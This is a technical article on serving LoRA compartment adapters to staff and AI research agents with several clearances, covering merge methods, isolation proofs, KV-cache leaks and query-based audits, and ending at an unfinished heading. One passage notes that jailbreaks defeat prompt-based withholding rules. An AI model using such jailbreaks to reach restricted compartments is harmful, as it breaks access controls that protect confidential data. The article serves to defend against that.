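# Combining compartment adapters for users and AI agents with several clearances

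## Compartments, clearances and adapters

Compartment adapters let an organisation train a language model on its confidential material without exposing all of it to every user. The organisation sorts the material into compartments, each requiring a particular permission. It keeps a shared base model that has not been trained on any of this material. For each compartment, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the base model. It loads each adapter only for users who have permission for that compartment.

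An AI lab might have four compartments. Data covers the sources of the lab's training text, the rules for filtering it and the proportions of the mix. Architecture covers the design of its models. Training covers optimiser settings, schedules and the logs of large runs, including failed ones. Serving covers the methods for running finished models cheaply for customers. One researcher studies how changes in the text affect training runs, and so has clearance for only Data and Training. The lab has four adapters, but none is right for this researcher or for an AI research agent with the same two clearances.

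The example is invented, but real labs also restrict access to information internally. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI develops internal projects under a system of "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can reach its code and data. While OpenAI was building its o1 model, only colleagues with access could discuss it with the team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the Financial Times. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the think tank RAND, recommends more compartmentalisation and makes it the central principle for protecting the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It also warns that the higher levels of protection would substantially restrict ordinary research, which is a good reason to want a model that can work within compartments.

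### Need-to-know

Under the need-to-know principle, people see a secret only if their work requires it, however trustworthy they are. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set up a uniform system for classifying and safeguarding American national security information. According to the IT Law Wiki, a person who wants access must generally show eligibility to the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information.

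Under the last condition, people whom the agency trusts equally can have access to different reports. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, as saying that an Iraq analyst has "no business reading reports from covert assets on Chinese military technology". The China analyst presumably has no business reading the Iraq reports either, though neither analyst outranks the other.

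For this reason, a clearance is best written as the set of all compartments that a person may access. The researcher's clearance set is {Data, Training}. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea by defining a "security domain" as a collection of records that require identical credentials. A login step maps each user's credentials to a subset of the domains.

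With ranks, by contrast, each person has a single rank and may read everything that people of lower rank may read. A lab with four ranks would need only four models, each trained on the material for its own rank and all lower ones. Sets of compartments need not nest this way. A colleague cleared for {Training, Serving} shares one compartment with the researcher, but each may read something the other may not, so a model trained for either would leak material to the other.

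Organisation charts fall between the two. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) arranges 20 roles in a tree in which each manager inherits the permissions of everyone beneath, up to a chief executive who may see everything. This suits many offices but fits the lab badly, since the head of Serving may have no more right to the Data files than a new recruit. Sets can express both ladders and trees (a "secret" clearance is the set that contains both the confidential and the secret material), so using sets throughout loses nothing.

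### Why a fact in the weights cannot be filtered out

Organisations mostly avoid the problem today by keeping their secrets out of the model. German describes retrieval-augmented generation as the usual arrangement in American defence and intelligence work. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a library of documents that the analyst may read and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model, which uses them to write an answer. The model's weights never change, so the software can control access by checking the user's permission for the documents before the model receives any text.

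The drawback is that the model works only from the passages the search finds, and never absorbs a field as an employee does over years of reading. A model given too little information cannot do the job, but as Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much." The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon has been considering training military versions of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then, models in those centres could read classified data but not learn from it.

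Learning here means fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment of a passage, and the training program measures the error and shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Over many thousands of passages, these small shifts add up in each weight, so a fact such as "the filter drops pages under 200 words" is not stored in any one place. Deleting the memo that states the fact removes it from a file store, but removing it from the weights requires training again without the memo.

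If the lab trained one model on everything and filtered its output, the filter would have to recognise a secret fact in paraphrase, in translation and in fragments spread over several answers. Even a filter that did this would miss a secret that shapes an answer without appearing in it. For example, a model trained on all four compartments might recommend a certain batch size to the researcher because of something in the Architecture files, and a filter that looks for Architecture facts would find none in the reply.

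Developers have instead tried to make the model itself withhold restricted information. The simplest way is to begin every conversation with an instruction about what each user may learn. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that users can override such instructions with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's rules. *SudoLM* (2024) trains a single model to release restricted knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key.

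Almheiri and colleagues measured how well a model can learn to refuse by role. They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on requests labelled with the asker's position, then tested each on 1,000 requests, half of which called for a refusal. On requests adapted from a public collection called Dolly, the models wrongly answered between 24 and 34 per cent of those they should have refused. The boundaries between roles were blurry in that test, because a clustering program had assigned the material to roles by similarity of meaning. Clearer boundaries may not solve the problem, though. The team also trained small classifiers to screen requests, and the best of these wrongly admitted 18 per cent of forbidden requests on the Dolly material and 28 per cent on a second collection, which the team had generated to fit the roles. Error rates like these might be tolerable for office etiquette,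 but not for protecting secrets, because a determined user can ask again.

A cleaner remedy is to train a separate model for each level of access, because a model cannot reveal data it was never trained on. *DOMBA* (2024) describes this as the basic approach. The objection has been that training many models is expensive, but adapters remove most of that expense.

### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A typical one in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes in a list of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to produce another list of 4,096. Ordinary fine-tuning may change any of the 16,777,216 entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W0 as it is and learns a correction to it:

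W = W0 + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same 4,096 by 4,096 shape as W0, so it can be added to W0. Together, B and A hold only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8 per cent of the number in W0.

The saving has a price, which shows when the matrix acts on an input x:

Wx = W0x + B(Ax)

The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 independent features of the input and change the output in only 16 independent directions. The number 16 here is called the rank. A higher rank allows a richer correction but needs proportionately more added weights, 524,288 for the same matrix at rank 64. Training normally begins with B at zero, so that the adapter changes nothing at first, and adjusts only A and B. An adapter for a whole model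 has one such pair for each matrix the developer chooses to correct.

Adapters greatly reduce the hardware needed for training. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained each adapter on a single graphics processor, whereas pretraining Falcon-7B, one of their base models, had taken 384. Because W0 never changes, removing the adapter restores the original model.

### One adapter for one clearance

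Suppose a user holds clearance for Data alone. The lab's server loads the Data adapter and computes with W0 + B_D A_D, where the subscript marks the compartment. The base model was trained on no secrets, and B_D and A_D were trained only on the Data files, so nothing from Architecture, Training or Serving affects the calculation. A jailbreak cannot reveal the secrets of those compartments, because the weights that would hold them are absent. This property is called isolation, and it means that no answer depends on data from a compartment outside the user's clearance set.

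Enforcement then means controlling which files a server may load for each user, which computer security has done for decades. In the scheme of Jayaraman and colleagues, the surrounding system keeps each user's list of permitted domains, attaches it to every query and never exposes it to the user. They count the access control as correct if every response comes only from parameters that belong to permitted domains or to no domain.

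The guarantee depends on information being filed in the right compartment. If someone pastes the data mix into a Training memo, the Training adapter will learn it. A secret that gets into the base model's training text is worse, since every user has the base model.

Researchers have proposed compartment adapters for several settings. Fleshman and colleagues imagine a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, and each receives an answer from the adapters they may use. Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, write mainly about companies with separate stores of data, but also mention government agencies and clinics. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) is intended for healthcare, finance and government. In their design, a valid key unlocks exactly one adapter, and a missing or false key leads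 to an adapter that blanks out private details. *SEQR* (2025) addresses how to choose among a user's authorised adapters.

These settings motivate the research, but the experiments were much more modest. Fleshman and colleagues used 21 public websites to represent access categories, and Jayaraman and colleagues used four public data sets. Both teams worked with models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) would want its researchers to use. The argument for isolation does not depend on model size, because it rests on the weights being absent. However, these experiments cannot show how well a larger model would learn a compartment's contents through its adapter.

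No frontier lab appears to have described serving compartment adapters to its staff or its research agents. This is only weak evidence that none does, because labs have little reason to publish their internal security. The nearest public account suggests that OpenAI controls access through retrieval. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that works across 70,000 data sets on a platform with more than 3,500 internal users. The assistant's access is "strictly pass-through", so employees can query only the tables they could already open, and a retrieval service checks permissions on internal documents as the agent runs. All the controls described in the paper act on tables and documents, and it doesn't mention adapters.

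### Two clearances at once

The researcher with {Data, Training} could switch between two adapters, asking Data questions of one and Training questions of the other, and each answer would respect the compartment boundaries. But some questions are joint questions, whose answers need facts from at least two compartments. For example, the researcher might want to know whether last spring's change to the rules for removing duplicate pages caused the sudden jump in error in a large run. The Data files record what the change removed and when, while the Training files record the step at which the error jumped. Neither adapter has trained on both sets of files.

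Since each adapter is a correction added to the same W0, the obvious move is to add both:

W = W0 + B_D A_D + B_T A_T

If the rule for combining two permitted adapters has not itself been trained on forbidden compartments, whatever the server computes from them depends only on permitted data, so isolation is preserved. Combining them can still reduce quality, because each correction was fitted with only W0 present. The Training adapter, for example, was never trained on inputs that the Data adapter had already shifted, and the two may push the same output in opposite directions. The resulting loss of quality is called interference, and nothing in the formula limits it.

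Some of the proposals already provide for this user. *PermDoRA* (2026), which uses a variant of LoRA, merges adapters according to a role's permissions. Jayaraman and colleagues either merge adapters or train a new one on the pooled data of several domains. With pooled training, the researcher would have one adapter trained on the Data and Training files together, with no second correction to clash with. The colleague who holds Training and Serving could not use it and would need another.

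## Ways to combine adapters and what each computes

One way to serve a researcher cleared for both Data and Training is to add both corrections to W0. Software libraries and papers include several other methods with similar names, and two operations both called "averaging" can produce quite different corrections from the same pair of adapters. A toy example shows how the methods differ.

In a small example, a layer takes two numbers as input, outputs two numbers, and has two adapters of rank 1. Adapter 1 has the column B = (1, 0) and the row A = (1, 0). Its A picks out the first input number, and its B adds that number to the first output. Adapter 2 has B = (0, 1) and A = (0, 1), so it adds the second input number to the second output. On the input (1, 0), adapter 1 adds (1, 0) to the base model's output, and adapter 2 adds nothing because the second input number is zero.

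### Adding and averaging

In output combination, the server keeps both adapters loaded, passes the layer's input through each and adds the results, which here gives (1, 0). It could instead add the two weight updates, B1A1 and B2A2, in advance and apply the total to every input. For LoRA the answer is the same:

B1(A1x) + B2(A2x) = (B1A1 + B2A2)x

This holds at every layer, so the whole model gives the same output either way, apart from rounding. It does not hold if the server runs the entire model twice, once with each adapter, and averages the final predictions, because the model has non-linear steps between its layers.

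The sum also fits into an ordinary adapter file. Put the columns of B1 and B2 side by side in one matrix, put the rows of A1 above those of A2 in another, and multiply:

[B1 B2] [A1; A2] = B1A1 + B2A2

The semicolon means that A1 sits on top of A2. Stacking preserves each adapter's correction exactly but increases the rank, so K adapters of rank r become one adapter of rank Kr. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two adapters of rank 16 make one of rank 32 with 262,144 weights, the same total as the two separate adapters. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by a constant divided by the rank, so keeping the old constant when the rank doubles halves both corrections without raising an error.

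Averaging divides the sum by the number of adapters. On the input (1, 0), the average adds (0.5, 0), because including adapter 2 halves adapter 1's correction even though adapter 2 contributes nothing. Summing avoids this, but if both adapters have learned the same behavior, such as answering briefly, the sum applies it twice.

*Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different Wikipedia article, and compared the directions of their weight updates. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average pair scored 0.0066. Updates this close to perpendicular duplicate very little, though adapters for compartments written in one house style might share more.

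Adding and averaging both scale every correction equally, so neither makes the adapter a question needs stand out from the rest. If K updates are perpendicular and equally large, the K − 1 that the question doesn't need are together √(K − 1) times as large as the one it does. With two adapters, the needed and unneeded parts are the same size, but with 25, the needed part is only about a fifth as large as the rest. Pulici and colleagues also tuned the multiplier on half of each collection's documents. On the other half, the tuned value beat plain averaging in only two of nine settings and did worse in four.

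### Averaging the factors

Since an adapter file holds A and B separately, it is tempting to average the As, average the Bs and save the two results. In the toy example both averages are (0.5, 0.5), and on the input (1, 0) the merged adapter adds (0.25, 0.25). The first number is half of what the true average gives, and the second should be zero. Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

((B1 + B2)/2) ((A1 + A2)/2) = (B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1)/4

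B1A1 and B2A2 are the updates that training produced, but each has a weight of a quarter instead of a half. B1A2 and B2A1 are cross-terms. Each joins the input features that one adapter detects to the output changes that the other makes, and no training run produced or tested these pairings. In the lab's case, a pattern that the Data adapter learned to detect would trigger a change that the Training adapter learned for some other pattern. With K adapters there are K(K − 1) cross-terms, and every term has a weight of 1/K². Dividing the summed factors by √K instead of K restores the weight of the trained updates to 1/K but leaves the cross-terms in place, so the toy example gives (0.5, 0.5).

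Factor averaging also depends on how each adapter's update is split into A and B. If we multiply adapter 2's B by 10 and divide its A by 10, their product is unchanged, so adapter 2 behaves exactly as before, but the factor average now adds (0.25, 2.5) to an input that adapter 2 ignores. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes, every LoRA update of rank r has infinitely many such factorisations, and any merge that works on A and B separately depends on which one each adapter has. But if all the adapters share the same A, averaging their Bs gives the exact average of the updates, and the rank does not grow. A lab could arrange this by fixing one random A for every compartment and training only B, though this would make the adapters somewhat less flexible.

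The problem is well known. *PreLort* (2026) describes it in federated learning, where a server combines adapters that clients have trained on private data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains that mixing the factors in unequal proportions λ and 1 − λ weights the trained updates by λ² and (1 − λ)², and merges the multiplied-out updates instead. According to *Merging Adapters*, AdapterHub's library combines A and B separately by default and normalises the weights, which gives the quarter in the toy example. Pulici and colleagues found that the merge they used from version 0.18.1 of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, applies the square-root scaling. For K equally weighted adapters, the corrections from the two libraries therefore differ by a factor of K.

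### Compressing a merge with SVD

Averaging the multiplied-out updates avoids cross-terms but brings back the higher rank. The usual remedy is singular value decomposition, or SVD, which rewrites any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = s1 u1 v1 + s2 u2 v2 + ...

In each piece, the row v is an input direction, the column u is an output direction, and the singular value s measures how strongly the matrix maps v to u. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the pieces are ordered from largest s to smallest. Truncated SVD keeps only the first r pieces. No matrix of rank r comes closer to M, measured by the sum of squared errors across all entries. Multiplying each kept u and v by its piece's √s gives the columns of a new B and the rows of a new A.

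The sum of the two toy adapters has two independent directions, both of strength 1, but a rank-one file can store only one direction. Because the strengths are equal, the choice is arbitrary, and the software could even return a blend of the two, but one independent direction is still lost. If adapter 2 were slightly weaker, with B = (0, 0.9), truncation would keep all of adapter 1 and drop adapter 2 completely.

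*LoRA Merging with SVD* (Tang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, compares "direct merging", which combines the factors, with "multiplied merging", which combines the products BA. It attributes the poorer performance of direct merging to cross-terms. It also reports that multiplied merging shows linear mode connectivity, meaning that the model's error does not rise sharply along the straight line between the sets of weights being combined. The paper recommends compressing the multiplied merge by SVD, which it concludes gives the better performance in a file as small as a direct merge.

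The experiments used rank-16 adapters for eight vision tasks, and Pulici and colleagues raise a good objection to them. Averaging the factors of eight adapters gives each trained update a weight of 1/64, compared with 1/8 when the products are averaged, so the comparison attributes the effect of much weaker updates to the cross-terms. As a control, the workshop paper added random noise with the same mean and spread as the cross-terms to the multiplied merge, but this left the trained updates at 1/8, so it does not separate the two causes. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it gives trained updates and cross-terms the same coefficient, and it still finds a loss of about ten percentage points across eight vision tasks.

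On text the loss was much smaller. Pulici and colleagues merged between 4 and 32 of their Wikipedia adapters and measured retention, the merged adapter's score on a document's questions divided by the score of that document's own adapter. They first averaged the factors with the wrong scale by mistake, and retention fell smoothly from 0.82 with four documents to 0.62 with 32, which looked like a normal effect of merging. Correcting the scale raised retention by between 0.18 and 0.35. The corrected factor average and the SVD-compressed average never differed by more than 0.035, and where the difference was clear, the factor average did better, even with its cross-terms. The team guesses, but has not tested, that adapters sharing input directions produce cross-terms that partly repeat what the adapters have in common.

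These scores mostly measured a reading skill that all the adapters shared, because the model had the relevant article in its prompt. Even an adapter trained on an unrelated article recovered 82 per cent of the advantage that a document's own adapter had over the base model. On fill-in-the-blank questions without the article, merges of 16 or more documents recovered only 12 to 16 per cent of the advantage, while a single adapter trained on all the documents together recovered 94 per cent. This second test is the relevant one for a compartment whose secrets exist only in the weights, and on it the decision to merge at all mattered far more than the choice of formula. The researcher has only two compartments, though, and with two articles from the same field every merge beat joint training, a result the team could not explain.

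### What truncation discards

SVD ranks directions by strength, which may not match their usefulness. An adapter trained for longer, or at a higher learning rate, may have larger weights and so displace an adapter with smaller weights from the compressed file. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several merging rules before and after compression to rank 16, using eight rank-16 adapters for CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model. It expressed accuracy as a percentage of what each task's own adapter achieved. For Iso-C, a rule that gives the merged directions equal strength, compression reduced the average from 75.9 to 65.7 per cent. This is perhaps unsurprising, since truncation by strength has no good way to choose among equally strong directions. On six language tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average for the same rule fell from 91.4 to 88.3 per cent.

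Their alternative compresses the adapters before merging them. It first rescales the adapters so that none dominates, then finds the r input directions and r output directions that best represent all of them. Each adapter becomes an r by r table in those directions. The method merges these tables, so the result has rank r and needs no further compression. Combined with TIES, a merging rule described below, this reached 69.8 per cent on the vision tasks, against 65.3 for the best version of TIES with compression afterwards.

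When a merging method uses shared directions, the lab has to compute them only from the adapters in the user's clearance set. If it computed one set from all four adapters for convenience and reused it for everyone, the researcher's merged adapter would depend on the Architecture and Serving files, if only slightly, and isolation would fail. Tuning has the same restriction, because a multiplier chosen by testing on Architecture questions depends slightly on Architecture data.

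### TIES and DARE

The operations so far treat every entry of an update alike. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", detects where adapters disagree on individual entries. If three adapters have the values 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 at the same position, a plain average gives 0.13.

1. Trim: in each adapter, set all but the largest entries to zero, ignoring their signs. Suppose this removes the 0.1.
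2. Elect a sign: add the remaining values, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The total is positive, so the merged entry will be positive.
3. Merge: average only the entries with the elected sign. Here that leaves 0.8 alone.

The merged entry is 0.8, and the adapter with −0.5 has no influence at that position. The first step assumes that small entries are mostly noise. The second and third steps prevent large entries from cancelling one another, but they also discard minority entries that may have been correct for their adapter's subject.

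TIES gives the exact sum when applied to the toy adapters' updates. Their non-zero entries never coincide, so it keeps both at full strength, and the input (1, 0) gets (1, 0). When applied to the factors, it gives A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 1), so the same input gets (1, 1), with the cross-term as large as the real correction. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* lists both versions, one built on the library's factor merge and the other on its SVD merge. Pulici and colleagues used the factor version and found its retention within 0.041 of the compressed average's, while He and colleagues applied TIES to whole updates, so results for "TIES" from different papers may come from different calculations.

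TIES also assumes that entries at the same position in two updates mean the same thing. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) presents KnOTS, a method meant to make this true by joining the updates into one long matrix and applying SVD to it. All the adapters then share one set of output directions, and the merging rule acts on what remains of each. In the language tests by He and colleagues, KnOTS raised uncompressed TIES from 90.7 to 92.9 per cent.

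DARE randomly removes entries, keeping each with a fixed probability and dividing those it keeps by that probability. With a probability of one half, an entry of 0.4 becomes either 0.8 or 0, so its expected value is still 0.4. PEFT uses one pruning function for both the trimming in TIES and the random removal in DARE. Hugging Face's *Model merge* lists the function's settings as the fraction of entries to keep, whether to pick them by size or at random, and whether to rescale them. DARE has no sign rule, so it needs another rule to complete the merge. *Latent Merger* (2026) scales and stacks the pruned adapters, and others follow DARE with TIES. He and colleagues found almost no difference between TIES alone and DARE followed by TIES when they merged whole updates. Both scored 63.4 per cent on the compressed vision merges and 90.7 per cent on the language ones.

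In the toy example, DARE with a drop probability of one half followed by addition gives (2, 0) or (0, 0), depending on chance. Over the millions of entries in a real matrix, these random differences largely average out, but two merges of the same adapters will still differ unless the lab fixes the random seed.

TIES and DARE change individual entries of an update, which destroys its low-rank structure. The result is usually a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which the server must either add to W0 or compress again by SVD.

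### Running costs, changed clearances and new files

The table shows the computation required for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two adapters of rank 16. Applying the base matrix takes 16,777,216 multiplications for each word or word fragment the model processes.

| Operation | Extra multiplications | When a clearance changes | New file that mixes compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or averaging outputs | 262,144 | Load a different list of adapters | No |
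| Stacking the factors (exact sum or average) | 262,144 | Stack again | Yes, with both adapters intact |
| Averaging the factors | 131,072 | Average again | Yes |
| Truncated SVD to rank 16 | 131,072 | Add and compress again | Yes |
| TIES or DARE on whole updates | None if added to W0, 131,072 if compressed to rank 16 | Merge again from the original adapters | Yes |

AdapterHub gives speed as the advantage of merging, since a merged adapter takes no longer to run than a single one. Merging saves little time for two compartments, because each adapter adds only 0.8 per cent to the multiplications. For an agent with 40 compartments, the separate adapters would add 31 per cent. A server can avoid even a single adapter's extra multiplications by adding the merged update to W0, but it then needs a full copy of the model for each clearance set. The rank-8 adapters of Pulici and colleagues had 21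 million weights each, and a full copy of their 8-billion-parameter model is nearly 400 times as large as one adapter.

If the researcher loses the Data clearance, output combination only requires removing the Data adapter from the list at the next query. With a merge, the lab has to build a replacement and delete every copy of the old file. Subtracting the Data update works for an exact sum, but not for a merge that has gone through truncation or TIES, which may have discarded part of the update. In a factor merge, a weight of −1 flips the sign of both A and B, so the signs cancel and the update is added instead of subtracted. AdapterHub therefore offers a variant that negates only B. Rebuilding from the original adapters is safer and can be quick. He et al. computed their shared directions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 21 seconds by working within the small space that the adapters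 span, compared with 691 seconds using the full matrices.

The new file is a more serious matter than the computing time. A merge of Data and Training contains knowledge from both, so the lab has to guard it as material that requires both permissions. Someone who obtains a stacked file can simply cut it into the original adapters. A full-rank average M gives little more protection against an insider who already holds the Data adapter:

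2M − B_D A_D = B_T A_T

One subtraction recovers the training update exactly. Compression makes the recovery approximate, but doesn't guarantee how much of the update remains. He and colleagues add that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to particular data, which complicates safety audits. Output combination creates no merged file, although the server still holds both adapters in memory while it answers the query.

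## Testing a combination for quality and isolation

The formulas give the correction a merge applies, but they don't show whether the researcher will get good answers or whether the server has loaded the right adapters. A combination can be perfectly isolated but useless, or it can answer well because it draws on files the user may not see. Jayaraman and colleagues address both problems in work presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They define correct access control, argue that adapters achieve it, propose two measurements for auditing it and compare three ways of serving users with several clearances.

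### A definition based on weights

A weight belongs to a compartment if training on the compartment's data changed it. The team allows answers to use only weights that belong to permitted compartments or to no compartment, and calls a response that follows this rule *relevant* to the user's clearance set.

The definition does not depend on the quality of the answers. A wrong answer computed from the right weights is still a relevant response, so an auditor could check the definition against the server's code and training logs without reading any answers.

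The definition is slightly too permissive if read literally. Suppose the lab trains a union adapter on the pooled Data and Training files. An answer from this adapter would count as relevant even for someone cleared only for Data, because the Data files affected all its weights, although the Training files did too. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that no compartment outside the clearance set may have affected the adapter that serves it. With that condition and a clean base model, the definition amounts to isolation.

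### Four premises

The argument for isolation is the same whether the lab adds adapters, merges them or trains on pooled data. It needs four premises:

1. The server has the user's true clearance set, and the user cannot alter it.
2. The server computes each answer with adapters trained only on compartments in that set.
3. The base model contains nothing from any compartment.
4. Nothing else that users share, such as a common adapter, contains compartment data.

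If all four hold, data from a forbidden compartment has no route into the answer, whatever the user types.

Jayaraman and colleagues assume that users cannot tamper with their credentials, and concede that anyone who did could get arbitrary information. This is an ordinary security problem, since a stolen password would also let an attacker into a file store.

A correct table of clearance sets and adapter files is not enough to ensure that each request uses only the right adapters, because servers reuse work between requests. Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each word fragment at each layer, which it uses in later steps. To save time, servers store these lists in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The stored numbers depend on which adapter was loaded when they were computed.

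Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that this dependence can get lost. A single server usually keeps the entries of different adapters apart, but a store shared by many servers may look entries up only by their text and the name of the base model. Suppose a colleague with Architecture clearance starts a session with the lab's standard instructions, and the server saves the resulting keys and values. The researcher's session then starts with the same instructions and retrieves the saved entry. With the Data and Training adapters active, the model writes an answer using keys and values that the Architecture adapter helped compute, even though nobody has attacked the system and no error appears.

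To measure the effect, the team trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways. On 100 short reviews, one adapter's accuracy fell from 94 to 64 per cent when the shared store supplied the other adapter's numbers. On 200 longer reviews, it fell from 94.5 to 71.5 per cent, and 28.5 per cent of the answers switched to the other adapter's label. This is an isolation failure by definition, because the answers depend on an adapter the request didn't select. It is less clear how much of a real secret could leak this way, because a positive or negative label is far simpler than a training recipe.

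A newer release of SGLang, one of the two serving programs in the study, includes an adapter label when it looks up a cache entry. The label records the adapter's name and file path but not its contents, so when the team replaced an adapter's weights in place, the server reused the old adapter's cached numbers for a prompt of 5,376 word fragments. The same could easily happen to a lab that finds an Architecture secret in a Training memo, retrains the Training adapter without the memo and saves it under the old name. The cache could then continue to supply numbers from the contaminated version. Song and colleagues fixed this in SGLang by adding a fingerprint of the adapter's contents to the lookup key, which changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds. With output combination, the fingerprint would have to cover every adapter in the list and each adapter's multiplier.

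Another safe option is to share only numbers that the base model computed with all adapters switched off. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. An adapter for school mathematics solved 54.4 per cent of 500 problems normally and 49.8 per cent with the shared numbers, while an adapter from a second training run lost 0.8 points. Each prompt contained the information needed for the answer. The loss could be larger for a fact stored in the adapter's weights, because the adapter processes only the last fragment of the prompt before it starts to answer.

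The premise about the base model is harder to test. Jayaraman and colleagues chose three data sets that appeared after their base models' training data ended. A fourth, the RCV1 collection of Reuters articles from 1996 and 1997, might have been in that data. The models predicted its text badly at first, so the team inferred that the models had either never trained on it or forgotten it. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, but *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on pretraining data do little better than guessing when the comparison is fair. A low score therefore cannot show that a base model never trained on a text. A lab has to rely on its records of what went into the training text, and should be especially careful with any internal code or messages.

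Sharing parts between adapters saves memory and training. *PermDoRA* puts a common baseline adapter underneath all its compartment adapters, and whether the compartments stay isolated depends entirely on the data used to train that baseline. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns of a similar problem in systems that compress many private adapters into one set of shared directions. Its own method trains the shared part only on public data, and private data affects only each user's separate remainder. A lab with compartments should follow the same rule for anything it loads for everyone.

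### Auditing by asking questions

A proof applies to a design, and the server that a lab actually runs may differ from the design, as the cache errors show. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore propose tests that an auditor can run by sending queries. They score each response from 0 to 1, for example by whether it is correct, and define the *access advantage* of a clearance set S over another set V that shares no compartment with it:

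average over questions about S of [score with S's adapters − score with V's adapters] ≥ α

The threshold α depends on the scoring method. The audit itself is a simple game:

1. The auditor logs in as a user with clearance set S and asks a question about one of its compartments.
2. The system checks the credentials and answers.
3. The auditor logs in as a user with clearance set V and asks the same question.
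4. The system answers again, now with V's adapters.
5. The auditor scores both answers and passes the system if the difference is at least α.

The auditor must be able to impersonate any user, which an ordinary user cannot do. The requirement that S and V must not overlap is more awkward. With four compartments, the auditor can compare the researcher with someone who holds Architecture, Serving or both, but not with the colleague who holds Training and Serving, even though an administrator could easily confuse the researcher's set with the colleague's. The auditor can instead ask both users only about Data, which the researcher may access and the colleague may not. The team did much the same for two data sets with three compartments each, where any two pairs of compartments overlap.

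The first of the two measurements, the Utility Gap Index (UGI), is the absolute difference in answer quality between the two users, averaged over all pairs of clearance sets. The strictest version measures quality by verbatim accuracy, the share of answers that match the expected answer word for word.

### What happened with two compartments

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each compartment, the team trained a rank-64 adapter in five passes over the data. It then compared three mechanisms for users with several clearances. *Activate* combines the adapters' outputs by averaging them. *Merge* combines the adapters into one new adapter with an SVD method, which the team tested against TIES and DARE and preferred. *Union* trains a single adapter on the pooled data.

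The table gives the UGI in verbatim accuracy for users with two compartments. In each cell, the first number is for Llama and the second for Mistral.

| Data set | Compartments in total | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 3 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.31 / 0.51 |
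| WMDP (multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge) | 3 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.49 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 4 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.26 |

Union has the largest gap in every row, often by a wide margin. The difference between Activate and Merge is small by comparison. The team trained each model only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The data sets also differ greatly in size. GPQA had only 360 training questions, 63 of them in biology, while RCV1 had 45,622 training examples.

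The conference version of the paper adds a fifth data set, PubMedQA, which consists of medical articles. A clustering program divided them into ten artificial compartments with very similar contents. On this data set, the gap was at most 0.01 for every mechanism on the three softer measures of answer quality. The paper doesn't report verbatim accuracy for PubMedQA.

Beyond two compartments, Activate's performance collapses, which the team calls "catastrophic", while Merge's declines gradually and soon overtakes it. On SimpleQA, Union kept its gap even beyond four compartments. This trend comes from a single data set, though both base models show it.

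Activate's collapse is puzzling because averaging LoRA outputs should be equivalent to averaging the weight updates. If the software worked this way, Merge's advantage must come from something else in the SVD method, perhaps its scaling or how it resolves conflicts between updates. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

### Training questions or new ones

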